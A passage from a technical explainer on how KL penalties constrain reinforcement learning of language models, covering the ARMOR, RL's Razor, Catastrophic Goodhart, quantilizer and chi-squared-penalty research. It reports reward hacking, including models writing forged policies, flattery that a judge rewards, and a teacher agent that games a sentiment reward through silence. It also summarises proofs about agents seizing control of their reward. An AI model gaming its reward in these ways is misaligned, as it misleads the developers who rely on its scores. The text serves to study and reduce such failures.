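The KL penalty penalizes a model for writing things the reference policy seldom writes, but barely penalizes it for no longer writing things the reference policy often writes. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) blame this asymmetry for a failure they found in training on mathematics.

Suppose a model knows ten ways to solve a problem and uses each 10% of the time. Training then makes it use one method almost always, with the small remainder split evenly among the other nine. The penalty measures $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the forward KL measures the same two policies in the opposite order:

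| Share left for the other nine methods | KL in the penalty (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the starting point) | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.01% | 2.3 | 8.0 |

Between the last two rows, the nine methods become a hundred times rarer, but the KL divergence rises by less than 0.1 nats. Once a model has mostly collapsed, collapsing completely adds almost nothing to the penalty.

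Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty, until its accuracy on a mathematics competition peaked. They then continued training from that peak with different KL weights, using the peak model as the reference policy. Without a penalty, competition accuracy fell immediately, although the model kept improving on the training problems. Weights of 0.001 (the value used for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1), 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the fall. A weight of 1.0 prevented it, but accuracy also stopped improving. As they raised the weight, the penalized divergence dropped sharply and the forward KL dropped much more slowly, as one would expect if the model was still abandoning solutions it used to find.

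To fix this, they add one correct answer from the reference policy to every group of sampled answers, so that training keeps reinforcing the old solutions, and adjust the objective to match. Average accuracy on three competitions rose by 5.2 points for this model and by 8.7 points for a newer 8-billion-parameter model.

They also measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. This is a rough test of variety, because a model that tries the same method 16 times gains little from the extra attempts. The score rose by only 1.8 and 1.6 points, so most of the improvement came from more reliably solving problems that the models could already solve occasionally. ARMOR seems to have prevented a loss of variety without adding much.

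These tasks had checkable answers, but the asymmetry is a property of the KL divergence, so it applies equally when the reward is a judge's opinion. The Llama model that answered every prompt with a forged policy shows how much variety a model can lose when a single exploit works on every prompt.

### What keeps an unpenalized model close

Even without a KL penalty, many models don't drift far from their starting point. The main reason seems to be that in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own answers.

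In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on new tasks, using language models and robot controllers. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier abilities. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot. They conclude that training on a model's own samples tends to find, among the many policies that solve a task, those closest to the original model, even without a KL penalty.

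The reason is easiest to see with a right-or-wrong reward. By the $\log(1/p)$ rule, a model that solves a problem 20% of the time can reach 100% with a KL divergence of only 1.6 nats from the original model if training makes its own correct solutions more common. Fine-tuning on a textbook solution that is no more correct, but that the model would write only once in a million tries, also reaches 100% but raises the divergence to 13.8 nats.

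*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes the lower forgetting to training on the model's own current answers rather than to choices such as the KL term. Supervised fine-tuning also forgot much less when the researchers generated new training answers from the current model at every pass through the data. Generating them once, from the initial model, wasn't enough. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also attributes the effect to sampling.

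This is good evidence against the claim that the KL penalty keeps training mild, at least for tasks with many equally good solutions. Tasks scored by a judge are different, because the bias toward nearby policies can only choose among policies with the same reward, and a judge that gives fractional scores produces few exact ties. A more distant answer that scores slightly higher then beats the nearest good one, if the model ever samples it. GPT-2 also trained on its own samples, and it still ended up producing gibberish without a penalty.

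The other restraints mostly affect speed:

- **Clipped updates.** PPO and GRPO stop rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it passes a set ratio to its value in the previous round. Liu and colleagues used a limit of 30% when training their judges. But the comparison is always with the last round, so the limits compound. A token that starts at one in a million could become near-certain in about 53 rounds.
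- **Small learning rates.** In the same study, the learning rate for reinforcement learning was a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning. This makes each step shorter but doesn't stop a long run from going far.
- **Early stopping.** This does limit the total distance, but someone has to know when to stop. In mathematics, a developer can check the answers. With the forged policies, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising, so a developer who trusted them would have kept one of the worst versions of the model.

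### Which exploits a weaker penalty lets in

Lowering $\beta$ doesn't make all bad habits more likely at the same time. Take the opening compliment from the earlier example, with a prior of 5% and an extra half point of reward, and compare it with a strange string of tags that earns the same half point but has a prior of one in a billion. The formula for the optimal policy, applied to each habit separately, gives these rates:

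| β | Opens with a compliment | Contains the strange string |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | under 1 in 500 million |
| 0.1 | 89% | 1 in 7 million |
| 0.03 | over 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

As $\beta$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the model visibly starts writing nonsense, but the flattery was already present at 0.1. A developer who sees the nonsense and restores the penalty to 0.1 will get fluent text again and may think the problem is solved. Removing most of the flattery requires a $\beta$ near 1, which would equally suppress any real improvement that was just as rare and just as well rewarded.

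The size of the penalty also doesn't affect which answers the judge prefers. In the experiment on political values, a smaller coefficient let Llama's stances drift further, but the preference data determined the direction. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that when rewards are based on a written list of criteria, even strong graders who apply the list correctly can favor answers that judges without the list consider worse overall. A heavier KL penalty would slow a model's progress toward such answers, but only a better list would stop the reward from favoring them.

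## Proofs that a small KL divergence can permit bad behaviour

A few researchers have tried to prove what a KL penalty can guarantee, rather than test what it does to particular models. Cohen and Hutter explain why imitation looks safe. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and hardly anyone who did would then let humanity die out. A machine that did both would be a terrible imitation of a person, so a good imitator very probably won't do both.

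One of the six counterarguments Cohen and Hutter reject comes from David Krueger, who suggested that "achieve X in the best possible way" is a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator that favors simple explanations might learn the first instead of the second. They reply that human data contradicts the first idea everywhere, since nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. They are also not very worried about stories about AI, because a model that continues a story about a superintelligence writes what a human novelist would write, and the novelist doesn't know a plan that would work.

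By contrast, they regard agents trained by reinforcement learning to plan over long periods as a real threat. A KL penalty combines the two, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that the combination can lose the imitator's safety. (Hutter is also on that team.)

### What an imitator can't rule out

The imitator in the proof is an ideal Bayesian. It considers every computer program that might describe how the humans act and gives each a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Programs lose weight when they predict the humans badly, and the imitator acts on the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

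We can alter any program that fits the human behaviour seen so far by adding a clause that switches to a plan earning nearly the maximum reward once event $E$ has happened. One of the paper's examples of $E$ is an action that will probably send an email to the White House. The original and altered programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so data from before then cannot change their relative weight. If the clause takes $\Delta$ bits to write, the altered program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.

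Left alone, the imitator would almost never act on the clause. But a policy trained on reward can act on it every time, and by the $\log(1/p)$ rule this takes a KL divergence of at most

$$\Delta\log 2\ \text{nats},\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something. $U$ is the reward function, and $v$ is the reward the plan has to beat. $\xi$ is the imitator's probability for everything that has happened so far, and $d$ is a constant for the code that searches for the plan. The printed theorem divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound. A 20-bit clause would add 13.9 nats to the KL divergence. This amount is added only once, because after the switch the policy does what the altered program predicts.

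The bound doesn't depend on how careful the humans were. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

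Another problem is that the penalty measures divergence from the imitator rather than from people. An imitator can predict people well and still do things that no person would, as in the earlier example of a model that sometimes writes nonsense. A policy that copies those mistakes exactly gets no penalty for them, so a small divergence from the imitator doesn't guarantee a small divergence from people.

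How much this matters for present assistants depends largely on $d$. Cohen and colleagues call it small, since it covers only a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But if that code took just 100 bytes, the bound would be 555 nats, while OpenAI's final summarization models had a KL divergence of only 14 to 18 nats. So the theorem implies very little about single answers. It is more worrying for long-running agents. An agent allowed 0.01 nats per token is allowed 1,000 nats over 100,000 tokens, and it could use more than half of that on one switch. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward requires something unacceptable, such as seizing control of the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to find out how. Nobody has shown that either is true of a deployed assistant.

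### A teacher who says nothing

Language models aren't ideal Bayesian reasoners, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether one has the same weakness. Their agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation. Mixtral, an open base model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. A classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment. These scores were the reward, and the agent's objective was to maximize their total within 256 tokens.

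An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because the agent either found a good strategy and ignored the penalty, or was penalized so heavily that it learned nothing. The researchers therefore built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over the whole conversation, and set the budget at 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing back, the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5, and the short turns left room for many more replies. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns to establish the silence, after which Mixtral predicted that it would continue. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model's conversations better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time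 and the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher repeatedly responds with silence to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" in even one in 22,000 real conversations, the rate that 10 nats corresponds to. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from Mixtral's imitation of them. But they didn't count such conversations, and web text presumably includes some blank templates and broken transcripts that Mixtral could have learned from.

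The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that a reward can push an imitator into a simple, self-sustaining habit with only a small KL divergence. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show reward-maximizing plans to be simple in general, because silence happened to be both simple and highly rewarded. They also found that lengthening the conversation without changing the total KL budget left silence as frequent as before at 10 nats and made it more frequent at 20. The divergence per token fell, so judging the model by that figure would have wrongly suggested that it was behaving more normally.

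### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns it.

Suppose two hypotheses about a clerk are still plausible. Under the first, she approves a request 90% of the time, refers it to a colleague 10% of the time and never deletes it. Under the second, she approves it 60% of the time, refers it 39% of the time and deletes it 1% of the time. The cautious imitator approves the request 60% of the time, refers it 10% of the time and never deletes it. In the remaining 30% of cases, it asks a person what to do.

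If the true description of the clerk is in the set, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the clerk. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the clerk, so any upper limit on the first also applies to the second. An action she would never take has an infinite penalty. Cohen had proved in earlier work that requests for help also become rare over time.

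People may have thought an ordinary KL penalty gave them this guarantee. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Training several models and taking the lowest probability any of them assigns might be a start, much as Coste and colleagues took the lowest of five reward scores. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

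### Rewards with very large errors

The theorem about imitators needs an agent that can plan. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe a failure that needs only a reward model with occasional enormous errors. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

Kwa and colleagues treat the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. Whether the KL penalty works depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Large errors become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, but more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, where a single extreme value can dominate an average. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any KL limit, however small, some policy beats the target while staying within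 the limit.

Here is an invented example. An exploit worth $t$ points has a prior probability of $1/t^3$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-t}$ in the light-tailed case. The policy uses the exploit in a fraction $10/t$ of its answers and otherwise copies the reference policy, so the average proxy reward always rises by about 10 points:

| Points from the exploit | Share of answers using it | KL, heavy tail (nats) | KL, light tail (nats) |
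|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, larger exploits need less KL divergence to produce the same gain in reward. Raising $\beta$ doesn't solve this. Even at $\beta=100$, the policy in the last row gains 10 points of reward for a KL penalty of 2, and a still larger exploit would incur a smaller penalty. The reference policy would give 99.9% of the same answers, so the average true value has hardly changed. "Catastrophic" here means that all the apparent improvement is fake, though the other 0.1% of answers may also be catastrophic in the ordinary sense for the users who get them.

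With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average true value rise indefinitely. In Gao's models, however, the gold reward fell. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption is the one that fails in practice.

A reward model can break that assumption without being biased. Suppose true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right about unusually good or bad answers but makes large random errors, averaging zero, about those within one standard deviation of the mean. The highest proxy scores then go mostly to mediocre answers that got lucky. However strictly one selects on the proxy, average true value levels off at about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but its effect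 on the argument is the same.)

### The tails of two real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. In the clearest test, Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores for strings of random tokens were harder to classify.

Since random sampling seldom finds extreme cases, they also used a search method designed for breaking chatbots' safeguards. The highest-scoring string it found had a reward of 2.24, which isn't especially high, and the Llama model would almost never write it. Using it in 1% of answers would take a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. For normally distributed rewards, the square-root relation allows a gain of about five standard deviations at the same divergence.

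This is decent evidence that these two models don't have the problem, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. Nobody has publicly tested commercial laboratories' reward models. Many current rewards have a fixed range, which rules out this particular failure. If scores must lie between 0 and 9, a policy within 0.02 nats of its reference can't raise the average by more than 0.9 points. But the judge that accepted Llama's forged policies also scored from 0 to 9, so a fixed range doesn't prevent reward hacking at larger KL divergences.

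Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does. That seems right, since training often stays mild without the penalty.

### A limit on every outcome

A KL divergence is an average, so a policy can meet a tight KL limit and still make one outcome far more likely. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method without this weakness, called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in some baseline distribution, such as the things a person might do, by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of actions, in proportion to their baseline probabilities.

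No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the baseline. If the baseline causes some harm on average, a quantilizer that samples from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. This holds no matter how wrong the utility function is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

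In the example with three answers about career ideas, the top 10% consists of all of answer C, which has a prior of 1%, and part of answer B. The quantilizer therefore gives C 10% of the time and B 90%. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 1.25 nats. The best KL-penalized policy with the same divergence gives C 37% of the time.

The difference is much larger for rare outcomes. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ has a KL divergence of at most $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, from its baseline. It can raise the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to at most one in 100 million. Another policy with a divergence of 2.3 nats could cause the same disaster 13% of the time.

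Best-of-$n$ has a similar limit, since choosing from $n$ draws can't make an answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Developers who pick the best of 16 answers therefore get a guarantee that PPO with a KL penalty doesn't provide, though it doesn't rule out bad behaviour that the reference policy already shows. Drawing many samples takes a lot of compute, and building the limit into a model's weights is harder. In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, one participant called training a quantilizer an open problem.

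The limit also weakens when an agent quantilizes repeatedly. If a disaster takes six decisions and the agent quantilizes each one at $q=0.1$, the probability of disaster can rise by a factor of a million. This is a strong reason to quantilize a language model's whole answers rather than its individual tokens. MIRI mentions repeated games as a weakness of the method, along with baselines in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility.

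*How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the guarantee on performance holds. The guarantee requires a limit on how far the proxy can underestimate an action's value. Without that limit, copying the baseline is the only safe choice. The baseline might do well on average because large hidden benefits offset large hidden harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits.

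Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple games with misleading rewards. In pinball, for example, the system could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers forever. Quantilizers did better than pure optimizers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game, and only at one setting. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred to a few thousand recorded games, so they only approximated the method in the proof.

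Limiting harm doesn't ensure benefit. Kwa and colleagues show that if errors in the score are independent of true value and have heavy enough tails, answers selected for very high scores have the same average true value as unselected ones.

### Penalizing the ratio itself

The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between an average and a limit on every outcome. KL divergence averages the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the policy's answers, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself:

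$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right]$$

Always producing a one-in-a-billion answer gives a KL divergence of 20.7 and a chi-squared divergence of about a billion. In the table of heavy-tailed exploits, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.02 as the exploit gets larger, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 10,000 to a million.

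Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that this kind of penalty protects the true reward. They assume only that proxy and true reward have some correlation $r$ on the reference policy's answers. In units of standard deviations, write the proxy as $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error of size $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Moving to a new policy can shift the average of that error by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

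$$\text{true gain}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same gain took a divergence of 4, the lower bound would be negative, so an improvement would not be guaranteed. The errors don't have to be independent or light-tailed, as long as their variance is finite. These assumptions are much more realistic for present assistants, because developers can estimate the correlation by having people rate a sample of the reference policy's answers, though these ratings are themselves a proxy.

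Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a chi-squared penalty to DPO with a change to one line of the loss, which replaces the logarithm of each ratio with the logarithm plus the ratio. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, the most that any answer's probability can grow changes roughly as follows:

$$\text{KL alone: } e^{R/\beta}\qquad\qquad \text{KL and chi-squared: } 1+\frac{R}{\beta}$$

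For $R=3$ and $\beta=0.1$, these are ten trillion and 31. The second is close to a quantilizer's limit of $1/q$. In the three-answer example, a policy trained at this $\beta$ with the KL penalty alone gives answer C more than 99.9% of the time. With the combined penalty, it gives C 21% of the time and B 79%.

Huang and colleagues use a small example to show why this matters when preference data is limited. A safe answer has a prior of 50% and a reward of one half. Two rare answers each have a prior of 1 in 2,000, and one of them is excellent while the other is worthless. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the reward model may swap their rewards. At $\beta=0.072$, the KL-penalized policy then gives the worthless answer half the time, and more often if $\beta$ is smaller. With the combined penalty, the policy gives it less than 1%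 of the time. A much larger $\beta$ would also protect the KL-penalized policy, but the policy would learn less from the rewards that were right. Their general proof assumes that raters follow the logistic formula and that the model can represent the best policy, neither of which is exactly true.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in practice, using the best coefficient for each. The RLHF test used a larger reward model as the true reward, as in Gao's experiments. In another test, a simulated system gave insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy reward put too much weight on saving money. Higher is better in both columns:

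| Training | RLHF | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on situations and actions | – | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | – | −47.6 |

For RLHF, both penalties performed far better than no penalty. Chi-squared performed slightly better than KL and varied less between runs, but the performance gap is well within the noise. The proofs describe worst cases, and an ordinary reward model at a moderate distance evidently isn't one.

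In the insulin results, the larger difference is between penalizing unusual actions and penalizing unusual states. Giving slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal, but the small reductions add up until the patient's blood sugar is far outside the healthy range. This barely raises a penalty that compares only actions, but it does raise one that also compares the states the patient ends up in. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, the two penalties are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that act over many turns or use tools, as developers now train agents to do, but their RLHF test covered only single answers.
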